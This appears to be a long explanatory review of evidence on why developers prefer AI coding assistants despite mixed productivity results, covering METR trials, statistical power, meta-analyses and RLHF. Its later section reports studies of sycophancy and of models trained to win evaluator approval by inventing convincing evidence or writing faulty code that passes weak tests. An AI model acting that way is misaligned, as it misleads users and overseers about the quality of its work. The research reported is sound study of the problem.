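Cunningham and Whitfill report that one of them started making personal apps once Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one at the first attempt. Work that would have taken months took minutes, which felt like an enormous gain in productivity, but they judge the gain in value to be modest. They suggest that tasks like this may partly explain why workers report feeling two to ten times as productive while economic growth has stayed modest.

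Tasks that people would not have done without AI can make up a good part of what they do with it. In an earlier analysis, METR collected 5,305 transcripts of work that seven of its technical staff did with the coding agent Claude Code in January 2026. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do the work without AI. Depending on the person, the estimates were 1.5 to 13 times the hours spent. METR treats these ratios as a loose upper limit on the true gain. One staff member went through eight pull requests and said they would not have done 3.5 of them without AI. Those 3.5 made up about 47 percent of the estimated time without AI. METR also cites an internal Anthropic survey in which staff said they would not otherwise have done 27 percent of the work they did with Claude.

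A large rise in output can mean a much smaller rise in value. METR (2026) returned to this problem in July and estimated the uplift for researchers at Anthropic. If AI multiplies their code output by eight, and they used to spend half their time coding, the square-root formula gives an uplift of √8, or about 2.8. If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, the estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. The uplift could be higher if AI also helps with their other work, or lower if the new code is just more verbose.

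### What 349 workers thought AI was worth

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers, academics and founders. It asked separately about AI's effect on their speed and on the value of their work. The median respondent thought AI made them three times as fast, while the medians on three questions about value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

The difference went in the direction that METR's analysis predicts, so respondents were not just giving the same inflated figure for everything. METR had expected an even larger difference. An academic might spend four hours of a 40-hour week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. That alone would make the week's work look 3.9 times as fast (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30), even if the website hardly mattered.

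But the sample was far from representative. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed responded, and those with strong views on AI may have been more likely to respond. METR worded two of the value questions so that their answers should match, but the answers were somewhat inconsistent. METR also looked more closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. It found public work by only two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the change.

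The median respondent said they would give up 29 percent of their salary for a month of AI. If a worker's pay exactly matched their output, losing a 1.4-fold gain would cut their pay by the same share (1 − 1/1.4), so the answer fits the low end of these estimates of value. The match may be a coincidence, because few salaries track output that closely and METR had to use a language model to guess respondents' salaries from their employers and locations. For a future survey, METR suggests taking AI away from some randomly chosen respondents for a month and asking what people would give up for other tools they use at work.

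### When an unmeasured benefit counts as evidence

Any preference can easily be defended by pointing to a benefit that nobody measured. If people like a tool that saves them no time, they may enjoy using it, and if they don't enjoy it, it may still spare them effort. Such a benefit counts as evidence for this explanation only if researchers test for it in a way that could show it is absent.

To test whether users gain such benefits, researchers have to decide beforehand what the benefit is, measure it separately from preference, and compare people with and without AI. The randomised scribe trial measured exhaustion this way and found an improvement. White and colleagues found no improvement in workload when they tested it the same way.

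People's choices can't replace such a measurement. When METR recruited developers for its follow-up trial at $50 an hour, more declined than before because they did not want to work without AI. METR thinks that paying less than in the 2025 trial also affected who took part. Turning down paid work is still stronger evidence of a preference than a rating on a form. But a developer who wrongly believed that AI halved their working time would also turn it down, so the refusals don't show whether developers gained anything from AI.

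The unmeasured benefit also has to explain why people prefer the assistant. If people like an assistant because it spares them strain, they should rate an annoying one poorly even when it makes them faster. In the RealHumanEval study, the larger CodeLlama model made participants faster, but they found it annoying and rated it poorly.

Ratings of effort are also imperfect, because participants know whether they have AI, and those who like it may rate everything about the session more favorably. This hardly matters if the claim is only that an hour felt easier, because the feeling is the benefit. The claim that AI prevents burnout is stronger, and researchers could check it using records of sick leave or resignations.

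Studies of programmers often measure satisfaction, which was among the most common subjects in the 39 studies that Mohamed and colleagues reviewed. But being satisfied with an assistant is nearly the same as preferring it, so satisfaction can't explain much of the preference. Only 15 percent of the studies covered more than three of five broad aspects of productivity, and few examined how people worked together.

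Studies also leave out drawbacks. Interviewees at BNY Mellon worried that junior developers who accept working code will not learn how to analyse a problem and will understand their own programs less well. Anyone who counts enjoyment as a benefit of an assistant should also count drawbacks like these, but nobody has measured the two together.

### Who gets the benefit

AI can benefit a worker without benefiting the employer. A developer who produces the same code in the same eight hours with less strain is better off, but the company gains nothing at first, though it may gain later if fewer people burn out or leave. If AI instead lets the developer produce twice as much for the same salary, most of the gain goes to the company. METR would therefore like to ask employers, as well as workers, how much they would need to be paid to give up AI for a month.

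An AI assistant can also help one person while making more work for others. A senior developer at BNY Mellon told Chen and colleagues that junior colleagues' AI-assisted code was often optimised for the wrong things, and that others then had to spend time fixing it. The junior developer might reasonably prefer working with AI, and a study that timed only their part of the job would record a gain.

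One developer in METR's 2025 trial used Twitter while waiting for an agent. This may well have made the developer's afternoon more pleasant, but it did not get the code to anyone sooner.

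## Third explanation: whether the studies could have detected a benefit

The third explanation is that the assistant did help the people who preferred it, but the studies that found no significant difference were too small or measured too coarsely to detect the benefit.

This explanation holds only if the assistant helped and its users had some way of noticing. Vaithilingam and colleagues published the time of every session in their early Copilot study, which makes it a good one for calculating how large a benefit a study could have missed.

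### What 24 programmers could show

Finished sessions were 65 seconds shorter on average with Copilot than with Intellisense (p = 0.53). With 40 finished sessions, that p-value means the difference was about 0.63 times its standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance. The standard error was therefore about 65 / 0.63, or 103 seconds.

A 95 percent interval for a sample of this size extends 2.02 standard errors in each direction. That gives 65 ± 208 seconds, or from about 2.4 minutes slower with Copilot to 4.6 minutes faster. Calculating the standard error from the individual session times instead gives 105 seconds and almost the same interval.

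Finished Intellisense sessions averaged a little over ten minutes, so the interval runs from about 23 percent slower to 44 percent faster. The result is compatible with both a slowdown as large as the one METR measured three years later and a very useful time saving.

The failure counts are no more conclusive. Five of 24 sessions with Copilot ended in failure, compared with two of 24 with Intellisense. If the tool made no difference, the seven failures would split at least this unevenly by chance about 42 percent of the time (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.42).

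The number of sessions needed with each tool for 80 percent power is roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / D²

where s is the standard deviation of the session times, about 331 seconds, and D is the difference the researchers want to be able to detect. For a 10 percent saving, D is 62 seconds.

| True saving with Copilot | Finished sessions needed with each tool | Power of the actual study |
|---|---|---|
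| 10% | about 440 | 9% |
| 20% | about 110 | 21% |
| 50% | about 18 | about 80% |

The study had 19 finished sessions with Copilot and 21 that counted towards the Intellisense average. A study of this size would reliably detect a tool that halved people's working time, but it would miss a 20% saving about four times in five.

These figures are approximate because they are based on the assumptions that two sessions by the same person are unrelated and that times follow a bell curve, and they leave out unfinished sessions. Allowing for the different difficulty of the three tasks would lower the required numbers by about a sixth, and comparing each person with themselves might lower them further. Replacing the unfinished sessions would raise them. These adjustments are far too small to close the gap between 20 sessions and 440.

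Low power also distorts the effects that small studies do find. In this study, the difference had to exceed about 212 seconds, or 34 percent, to be significant. If the true saving was 10 or 20 percent, any significant result would have exaggerated it.

The same caution applies to the RealHumanEval study. Only GPT-3.5 significantly reduced the time per task, but the larger CodeLlama model and GPT-4o saved almost as much, so it would be odd to conclude that GPT-3.5 alone helped.

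### Whether users could have noticed

Copilot may have saved time that the study had too little power to detect, but that doesn't explain how the participants would have known. If 40 sessions are too few to distinguish a 10 percent saving from chance, the two sessions each participant completed are also too few.

Participants saw things that the researchers' timings did not record. Someone who watches Copilot write a routine they would otherwise have had to look up has direct evidence that it saved them a search. It is harder for them to see whether debugging afterwards took up the time they saved. Their preference is therefore some evidence of a benefit at particular moments, but weak evidence about the overall benefit.

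People who have used an assistant for months have more evidence about whether it helps them, at least if they sometimes work without it. But the developers in METR's study logged their own times for weeks and still thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

### Trials that did find a gain

Weber and colleagues designed their study partly to avoid a weakness in the earlier Copilot study, where people who had almost finished after 20 minutes counted as failures, just like those who had written nothing. Weber and colleagues also had 24 usable participants, but they split each 15-minute task into small requirements and counted how many each person implemented per minute. Everyone worked once with Copilot, once with a GPT-3 chat tool and once with only a web browser.

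Participants implemented about 65 percent more requirements with either assistant than with the browser, and the share they implemented correctly did not differ significantly. They also rated both assistants higher for satisfaction and efficiency, so the preference shown in their ratings agreed with their performance.

A finer measure probably made the benefit easier to detect, but the tasks may also have made the benefit larger than it would be in real work. The instructions came as a list that people could paste into the assistant, and one participant pointed out that real work rarely arrives in that form. Another participant finished in under four minutes after pasting in the description and, as far as the researchers could tell, did not check the code thoroughly. The statistical evidence for a difference across the three conditions was also not very strong (p = 0.037).

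In a larger Google trial on more realistic work, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (*How much does AI impact development speed?*, 2024) randomly assigned 96 of the company's engineers to work with or without three AI features in their usual editor. Each engineer started from ten unfamiliar files containing 474 lines of code and had to add a service that logged messages, update the build and test files, and get all the tests to pass.

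Engineers with AI took 96 minutes on average and those without it took 114. The researchers compared the logarithms of the times and found a significant difference (p = 0.038). When they controlled for seniority and for how much people normally code and use AI, they estimated that engineers with AI took 21 percent less time, but the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.086), with an interval from 40 percent less time to 3 percent more.

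So whether Google's trial counts as finding a gain depends on which of two reasonable analyses one uses, although both point to a useful saving. The standard error in the second analysis was 0.14 on the logarithmic scale. With that much uncertainty, a trial has only about a 40 percent chance of reaching significance if the true saving is 21 percent, and the saving would have to be nearly a third for that chance to reach 80 percent. The trial was expensive, with ninety-six professionals working for around two hours each, but it was still rather small for the question.

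The trial also tested Google's own tools on Google staff in the summer of 2024. Paradis and colleagues warn against assuming that the figure holds for other tools or later years.

### Combining the studies

Researchers can partly overcome low power by pooling many studies. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined 16 estimates from 14 programming studies and found an average gain of 0.33 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.58. The 14 studies do not include any of the four early studies that found a preference-performance gap. A study comparing two separate groups needs about 144 people in each to detect an effect of 0.33 with 80 percent power, far more than most experiments in this field have.

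That supports the third explanation, because assistants did help programmers on average and a typical small study would often have missed the benefit. But the effect varied widely between settings.

| Setting | Studies | Average gain, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 7 | 0.73 |
| Companies | 3 | 0.19 (not significant) |
| Open-source projects | 4 | 0.01 (not significant) |

In these data, assistants gave the largest benefit on short laboratory tasks, although people who defend assistants against disappointing experiments often say that short, artificial tasks hide the benefit. Such tasks tend to be self-contained and clearly specified, which suits a language model, and they leave out code review, old code and coordination with colleagues.

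Study quality may also matter. The studies that Maier and colleagues judged to have a higher risk of bias showed an average gain of 0.50, against 0.08 for the others, though the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.089). They rated Weber and colleagues' study high-risk, and it was one of the two studies that raised the average gain most. The average gain stayed positive and significant whichever single study they left out.

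### How a design can hide a gain

Short tasks can still hide a benefit when they are too easy. In the Copilot study, all 16 people who did the easy task finished it, so no tool could have raised the completion rate (a ceiling effect). Completion time has a similar limit, because everyone has to read the instructions and check the result whatever tool they use. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, students took 4.0 minutes on the easiest task with AI and 3.9 without it. On the hardest task, those with AI took about half as long. A study that used only the easiest task would have found no benefit, although the researchers did not test either difference statistically.

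Short sessions also give people little time to learn the tool. The Copilot participants had a quick tutorial and then at most 20 minutes. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (Fares and Herbold, 2026) is a case study of four programmers of industrial robots who had longer. They worked on two days, eight weeks apart, and did half their tasks with Claude Code, running an open-weight model, and half without a coding agent.

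The agent did not make these programmers more productive, except at generating highly repetitive code. Their results with it were better on the second day, particularly in following the company's programming standards. The programmers had been free to practise in between, but the researchers had also reconfigured the agent to consult the programming manual without being asked. With only four programmers and two changes at once, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from practice. Still, the improvement shows why a first session may be a poor guide to a tool that people will use for years.

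A trial can also lose power when people ignore their assignment. In March 2026, Anthropic randomly assigned 400 social scientists who had not yet adopted coding agents to receive two months of access to Claude Code, its own coding agent. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports that over the following six months they started 14 percent more empirical projects than a control group but did not submit or post more papers.

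The two groups used AI at similar rates. In the group with free access, 42 percent used it for analysis, compared with 35 percent of the control group. For data cleaning, the figures were 34 and 25 percent. Even if AI doubled the output of everyone who used it for analysis and did nothing for anyone else, average output would be only about 5 percent higher in the group with free access than in the control group (1.42 / 1.35).

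This makes the lack of extra papers hard to interpret. Six months is also a short time to take a new project to submission. The trial has not followed the extra projects long enough to tell whether they will become papers later or are the kind of work that people start because AI makes starting easy.

### When people won't work without AI

METR's follow-up to its 2025 trial had a problem that more participants would not have solved. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush et al., 2026) describes the study, which began in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories. As before, developers listed their tasks first, and the tasks were then randomly assigned to allow or disallow AI.

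| Developers | Change in working time when AI was allowed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial (16) | 19% more | 2% more to 39% more |
| Follow-up, returning (10) | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| Follow-up, new (47) | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

Neither estimate from the follow-up is statistically significant, but the change between the trials is harder to attribute to chance. If the first and second rows are treated as independent, a shift as large as this one, from 19 percent more time to 18 percent less, would occur by chance about 2 percent of the time. The comparison is rough, because only ten of the original 16 developers came back, and they may not be typical of the group. It suggests that something changed, which could be the tools, the developers' skill with them, or which developers and tasks entered the study.

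METR (2026) thinks the last of these badly distorted the results. Some developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30 to 50 percent of those who did take part said they had withheld some tasks they did not want to do without it. One described avoiding any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

In an invented example, a developer has ten tasks. Nine take two hours each by hand, and AI shortens each by 5 percent. The tenth takes 20 hours by hand and two hours with AI. If the developer withholds the tenth task from the trial, the trial will measure a saving of about 5 percent, however many such developers it recruits. If the developer includes it, the average saving per task, calculated with logarithms as METR does, is 24 percent, and AI cuts the total work from 38 hours to about 19.

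METR's argument depends on developers knowing which tasks AI will speed up most, and in the first trial they judged this fairly well. AI would probably have sped up the tasks they withheld from the follow-up by more than average, even if by less than they expected.

The cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made the selection bias worse. A developer who believes that working without AI wastes half a day may accept that at the higher rate and refuse at the lower one. METR considers higher expectations of AI the main reason for the refusals, but it can't separate their effect from that of the pay cut.

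Some developers also failed to finish tasks they were randomly assigned to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If people abandon the hardest tasks when they have no AI, the remaining unaided tasks are easier, so working without AI looks faster than it is. People running agents logged their hours unreliably, which could bias the estimate in either direction.

For these reasons, METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound and that AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier. But it calls its data very weak evidence about the size of the increase.

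The follow-up is not clear evidence of another gap between preference and performance, because the developers' preference for AI helped to produce the low estimate of time saved, perhaps 4 percent for the new recruits. Developers' refusal to work without the tool kept out the people and tasks for which AI seemed most valuable. As people become more attached to an assistant, it becomes harder to run a trial that shows whether their preference is justified.

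Other designs also have drawbacks. METR is considering shorter, better-paid experiments and fixed tasks that developers can't choose. It could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing, which would stop them from withholding particular tasks. But that would reduce the trial's statistical power, and developers who won't do half their work without AI are even less likely to risk being assigned to do all of it without AI.

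### Tools that no longer exist

The results from 2022 to 2025 do not describe the tools people use now. Current agents can often finish a task that would take a skilled person a day. Even an older study with ample statistical power and an excellent design can be useless to a company deciding whether to buy this year's product.

Researchers have trouble keeping up with new models even within one project. When the sessions for *Direct Manipulation and Natural Language Programming, Together at Last?* (2026) began in August 2025, Copilot running GPT-5 was among the best assistants available. By July 2026, the researchers felt obliged to try the same tasks with Claude Code and Opus 4.8. They expect that a newer agent would have come closer to matching the visual editing methods that beat Copilot.

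Maier and colleagues found no sign that gains grew between 2022 and 2025, but this is only weak evidence against the idea that better models help more. They ordered the studies by publication date, and half of the 16 estimates come from tools based on GPT-3 or its offshoot Codex, including several published in 2024 and 2025.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) directly compared successive kinds of tool, using records from more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each person who adopted a tool with a similarly active person from a year earlier, to avoid comparing adopters with people who were also using AI without the researchers' knowledge. Commits, or saved sets of changes, rose by 40 percent with autocomplete, 140 percent for people who added agents that work alongside the developer, and 180 percent for those who also used agents that work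 alone.

Much less of this increase reached users. The same full set of tools increased the number of projects by 50 percent and releases by 30 percent. Researchers studying the same developers could therefore report a near-tripling or a modest improvement, depending on what they counted. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found a likely cause in data from 718 firms. Agents raised coding productivity, but reviews took longer and more changes needed revision, so some of the gain did not carry through to releases.

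These developers were not randomly assigned to their tools, and people may adopt an agent when they are about to start a busy project. *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (2026) tries to address this by comparing 16,223 Microsoft engineers with themselves from week to week. For the same amount of coding time, they completed 40.5 percent more pull requests in their weeks of heaviest Copilot use than in weeks without it. This comparison removes differences between people but not every difference between weeks, since engineers may turn to Copilot when the work suits it.

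There is less randomised evidence on agents. Anthropic's trial measured research projects and papers and did not time any tasks. The robot programmers used a current agent program with a weaker model. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) gave 54 computer science students either an agent that edited their code or a chatbot that supplied only short, generic snippets. Both ran on GPT-4.1, a model from early 2025, and no student worked without AI.

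Students who used the agent built a small web game faster and more accurately, but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on questions about how their own code worked. A difference that large can be detected with only about 25 people in each group. These students also reported understanding their code less well, but still preferred agents for their speed and ease of use. A study of this size can detect large harms as well as large benefits, and this one found both. Whether the result counts as a preference-performance gap depends on whether the students needed a working game or needed to understand it.

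None of these three trials compares experienced programmers using one of the best agents of late 2026 with similar programmers working unaided. Given METR's problems, it may be hard to find enough volunteers willing to work unaided.

### What low power cannot explain

A study with too few participants can produce an inconclusive result even when the benefit is real, but small samples don't explain all of the disagreement between studies. Maier and colleagues estimate that about 99 percent of the variation among the results they analyzed reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) argues that, across four of the best-known results, gains are concentrated in clearly defined tasks and among people who know less about the project. Some studies found no benefit because the assistant gave their participants little or no help with the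 work they were doing.

Low power also does not explain significant harms. Shen and Tamkin's participants scored lower on a quiz after using AI, and Balepur and colleagues' students understood less of their code. A larger sample would have measured those losses more precisely, but it probably would not have shown gains instead.

METR's 2025 trial is the clearest exception to the third explanation. On a logarithmic scale, the 20 percent time saving developers believed in and the 19 percent increase the trial measured are about five standard errors apart. Even if the true standard error were twice as large, the developers' estimate would lie well outside the plausible range.

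## Fourth explanation: assistants are trained to win approval

The gap could also come from how assistants are trained. Developers train most chat assistants to produce answers that people rate highly, and a highly rated answer is not always the most useful one. This could explain the gap only if raters reward qualities other than usefulness, training makes the assistant show more of those qualities, and users like the result without benefiting from it.

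### How ratings shape an assistant

A language model first learns to predict text, and developers usually then train it on examples of good answers. Ratings come in after that, through reinforcement learning from human feedback. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, describe the usual steps:

1. People see two or more answers to the same request and choose the one they prefer.
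2. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. It gives each answer a score, with higher scores for answers that people would be more likely to choose.
3. The assistant writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

The reward model stands in for human raters because they cannot judge every answer the assistant writes during training. It also inherits their blind spots. If raters regularly overlook a certain kind of bug, answers with that bug will score as well as answers without it. Some developers now use AI judgements for part of the first step, so their reward models inherit blind spots from the AI as well.

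Companies can also use feedback from their customers to train assistants. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model for many ChatGPT users, because the update was too sycophantic, meaning that it tended to agree with, flatter or validate users at the expense of accuracy. OpenAI blamed a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In a post quoted in *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar et al., 2025), the company said that the change "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been limiting sycophancy.

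### How a worse answer can score higher

Suppose a student's program prints the wrong total. She tells the assistant she suspects a rounding error, but the loop is actually skipping the last item. Suppose also that the reward model gives an answer 0.24 points for being correct, 0.20 for agreeing with the user and 0.12 for being well written.

| Answer | Correct | Agrees | Well written | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
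| Blunt note that the loop skips an item | 0.24 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Clear guide to fixing the rounding | 0 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| Clear explanation of the loop error | 0.24 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.36 |

Correctness earns more than anything else, but the guide to rounding still beats the blunt note, because agreement and good writing together outweigh it.

The difference in score determines how often raters would choose one answer over another:

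probability of choosing the first answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(first score − second score))

The guide to rounding scores 0.08 more than the blunt note, so raters would choose it 52 percent of the time, a preference too slight to notice by reading through the ratings. But an assistant that always gave the higher-scoring of these two answers would give the wrong one every time. Real training doesn't go that far, but it does make the higher-scoring answer more likely.

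The clear explanation of the loop error beats the other two, so rewarding agreement does no harm here if the assistant can also write a good correction. It would also do no harm if the student had been right about the rounding.

### Early evidence from ratings

Sharma and colleagues used a formula of this kind to find out what raters reward. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset of human preferences and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people had chosen. Raters also favoured truthful answers. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, which is why the invented weights above are so small.

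The researchers then tested the reward model behind Anthropic's assistant Claude 2 on 266 misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user's mistake above a bare correction 95 percent of the time. Corrections that also explained the mistake usually scored higher than the persuasive answer, but on the hardest misconceptions they still scored lower 45 percent of the time. The test was severe because the researchers had picked each persuasive answer as the best of 4,096 attempts.

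The effect on the assistant was mixed. As reinforcement learning went on, Claude 2 gave more biased feedback on users' work and repeated more of their mistakes. But when the researchers used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from another model, the chosen answers repeated fewer mistakes. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so ratings can't be the only cause.

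In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues compared models before and after this kind of training. One model answered questions about long passages and another wrote short programs. Human evaluators had three minutes to judge whether an answer was correct and ten minutes to judge a program, and they earned more for judging correctly. "Approval" in the table means that the evaluator judged the output correct.

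| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs approved, before | Wrong outputs approved, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar answers | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, votes from a public website | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness barely changed. After training, the question-answering model invented more convincing evidence for its wrong answers. The programming model wrote faulty programs that were harder to read and could still pass every test the evaluators thought of.

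Wen and colleagues had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem, which imitated how their evaluators checked code. The programming result therefore shows what can happen when training rewards passing a weak check, such as a hurried rater's review. When the researchers rewarded full correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled evaluators much less often.

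These models were small by 2024 standards, and the evaluators judged answers rather than using them to get something done. Still, this is the most direct evidence that training can raise approval without raising effectiveness.

In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2023), twelve programmers compared ChatGPT's answers to Stack Overflow questions with human answers. They preferred the human answer 65 percent of the time, although the paper is often taken as evidence that programmers prefer wrong answers if ChatGPT words them well. When they did prefer ChatGPT's answer, it was wrong in 77 percent of cases.

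ChatGPT had answered five of the eight questions incorrectly, so someone who picked among its answers at random would have chosen a wrong one about 63 percent of the time. With only about 20 such choices, the difference between that rate and the observed figure could easily be chance. Ten of the twelve programmers named correctness as a main reason for their preferences, but they failed to spot 39 percent of the incorrect answers. Seven said that ChatGPT's logical, readable explanations had made them believe a wrong answer, much as research on processing fluency would predict. They seem to have wanted correct answers but misjudged which ones were correct. A rater who makes the same mistake during training will reward a wrong answer even while trying to reward correct ones.

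### How strongly raters favour agreement

A good assistant should agree with a user who is right, so counting every agreement as sycophancy exaggerates the problem. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore separated agreement with valid claims from agreement with invalid or doubtful ones in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta. They used a language model to grade answers from three human preference datasets: the Anthropic data that Sharma and colleagues had analysed; data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on answers from competing models; and data from Community Alignment, a project with raters in five countries.

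| Data | Preferred answer agreed more | Equally | Less | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often strongest where agreement is appropriate. But even when users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. So what a model learns depends on who rates its answers and what the developer asks them to judge.

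The finding is less of a reversal than it seems, because both studies found a slight preference for the more agreeable answer and differ mainly over how much it matters. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer was preferred in about 59 percent of the Anthropic pairs. Sharma and colleagues' estimate of up to 6 points for any one feature, with the others held constant, would put that share at no more than about 56 percent. The invented example shows why a slight preference could matter after training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that a model trained mostly on users who are right might still learn that agreement is rewarded in general.

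The researchers trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on another language model's judgements rather than on these preferences. The judge's instructions either emphasised values such as supportiveness or empathy or played them down. Emphasising them raised inappropriate agreement by only about 3 percentage points, even though the researchers had selected values that were likely to favour sycophancy. Values picked at random sometimes increased such agreement and sometimes reduced it.

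Giving the assistant information about the user had a larger effect. Across 14 models, inappropriate agreement rose by 7 points when a profile of the user appeared directly before the question. Some agreement therefore depends on what the assistant has been told about the user, regardless of what its developers rewarded.

### Whether users like a sycophantic assistant

The strongest evidence that people prefer assistants that approve of them comes from personal advice. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 participants described a real conflict in their lives to a chatbot that either endorsed what they had done or disapproved of it. Those with the endorsing chatbot were more convinced that they had been right and less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated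 its answers higher and said they were about 13 percent more likely to use it again.

Another experiment varied the tone of the advice separately from its content. A warm, human-like style made no significant difference to how participants rated the quality of the advice or whether they would come back. This suggests that people liked being told they were right, whatever the tone. But the experiment compared endorsement with disapproval and had no neutral chatbot, so a dislike of criticism may explain some of the difference between the two.

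It is also hard to say how well advice like this works. In the two experiments with invented conflicts, an online community had already judged the person to be in the wrong, which gives some standard for comparison. Participants' own conflicts had no such standard, and some participants may have been right.

Bo and colleagues studied sycophancy in a task with measurable results. They asked 24 students with little machine learning experience to improve two models, each with four planted errors. One model, for example, had ten times as many training examples of one kind as of the other. Each student used a sycophantic chatbot for one task and a more corrective one for the other. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1, and a separate program identified the student's mistaken beliefs for them. The sycophantic chatbot supported those beliefs, while the other corrected them.

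With the sycophantic chatbot, students did significantly worse, corrected fewer of their misconceptions and more often followed unhelpful advice. Yet they rated both chatbots about equally helpful and reliable, and 71 percent said they noticed no difference. With 24 people, the study could reliably detect only differences of nearly 0.6 standard deviations or more, so it may have missed a mild preference.

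The students did not give the chatbot lower ratings for making their work worse, so ratings like theirs would give a developer no reason to choose the chatbot that helped more. This differs from the problem Cheng and colleagues found, because the students were not rewarding the chatbot for agreeing with them.

The two chatbots were also artificial extremes. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four personas of GPT-5.4-mini, including an ordinary assistant. This default persona had no special instructions. Two others were told to be mildly or strongly sycophantic, and the objective persona was told to judge claims on their merits and hold its position unless the user offered a good reason to change it.

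Naveed and Fain measured accuracy with standard test questions, including a set in which a simulated user repeatedly pushed for a wrong answer. To measure satisfaction, they had 200 people each discuss three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one persona. Another 198 people each wrote two emails, got feedback from one persona and revised them. A language model scored the emails from 0 to 5.

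| Persona | Accuracy, no pressure | Accuracy under pressure | Satisfaction (out of 5), against objective | Gain in email score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53.0% | 81.9% | – | 0.34 |
| Default | 54.3% | 59.6% | +0.64 | 0.29 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 53.6% | 44.7% | +0.47 | 0.32 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 53.6% | 8.7% | +0.52 | 0.24 |

Average satisfaction was 3.76 out of 5 with the objective persona and 4.41 with the default. People found the objective persona less respectful than any of the others and trusted it less than the default. But the quality of the finished emails did not detectably differ. The 95 percent interval for the difference in quality between the objective persona and the default ran from 0.13 points worse to 0.18 points better, which makes a large difference unlikely on a task this easy.

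The two sycophantic personas earned no more approval than the default, which already sided with users' stated views in 72 to 80 percent of the test questions. Training may already have made the assistant about as agreeable as users like. Or, more simply, people may be equally happy with any assistant that doesn't argue with them.

By the accuracy figures, the default persona often gave up correct answers that the same model could defend when instructed to. But nobody in the study had to choose between a correct answer and a pleasing one. The people who rated their satisfaction were discussing matters of opinion, where no answer was correct. The instructions changed both the assistant's tone and its willingness to disagree, so Naveed and Fain can't tell whether people disliked the tone or the disagreement.

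### A wrong answer or none

When an assistant can't answer a question correctly, it can decline or invent an answer. In Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, 599 people each read 18 questions with responses that appeared to come from a live AI system. Some responses were correct, some were invented, and for most participants a few were refusals. Participants rated their satisfaction with every response from 1 to 5, and rated the accuracy of the correct and invented answers.

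They could partly tell the difference, rating correct answers about 0.8 points more accurate than invented ones. They were also more satisfied with the correct answers, but they were much more satisfied with invented answers than with refusals, by roughly 1.6 points. Refusals without an explanation averaged about 1.2, close to the bottom of the scale. Adding a short reason raised this to 1.9 when the system refused two of 18 questions, but made no significant difference when it refused four.

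If a developer used these ratings directly as a reward, an assistant would score better by guessing than by refusing, even if every guess was wrong. This is an especially clear example of how training for approval could make an assistant unhelpful, because it doesn't depend on raters mistaking wrong answers for correct ones. However, participants were answering general-knowledge questions they hadn't asked, and a wrong answer had no consequences for them. Someone who had acted on a wrong answer might have rated it differently.

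Participants' overall ratings at the end were no lower on average for systems that refused than for the one that always answered. The same people might therefore reward guessing if a developer asked about each answer, but not if it asked about the whole session. Training usually relies on comparisons of single answers.

### Preferences that need no training for approval

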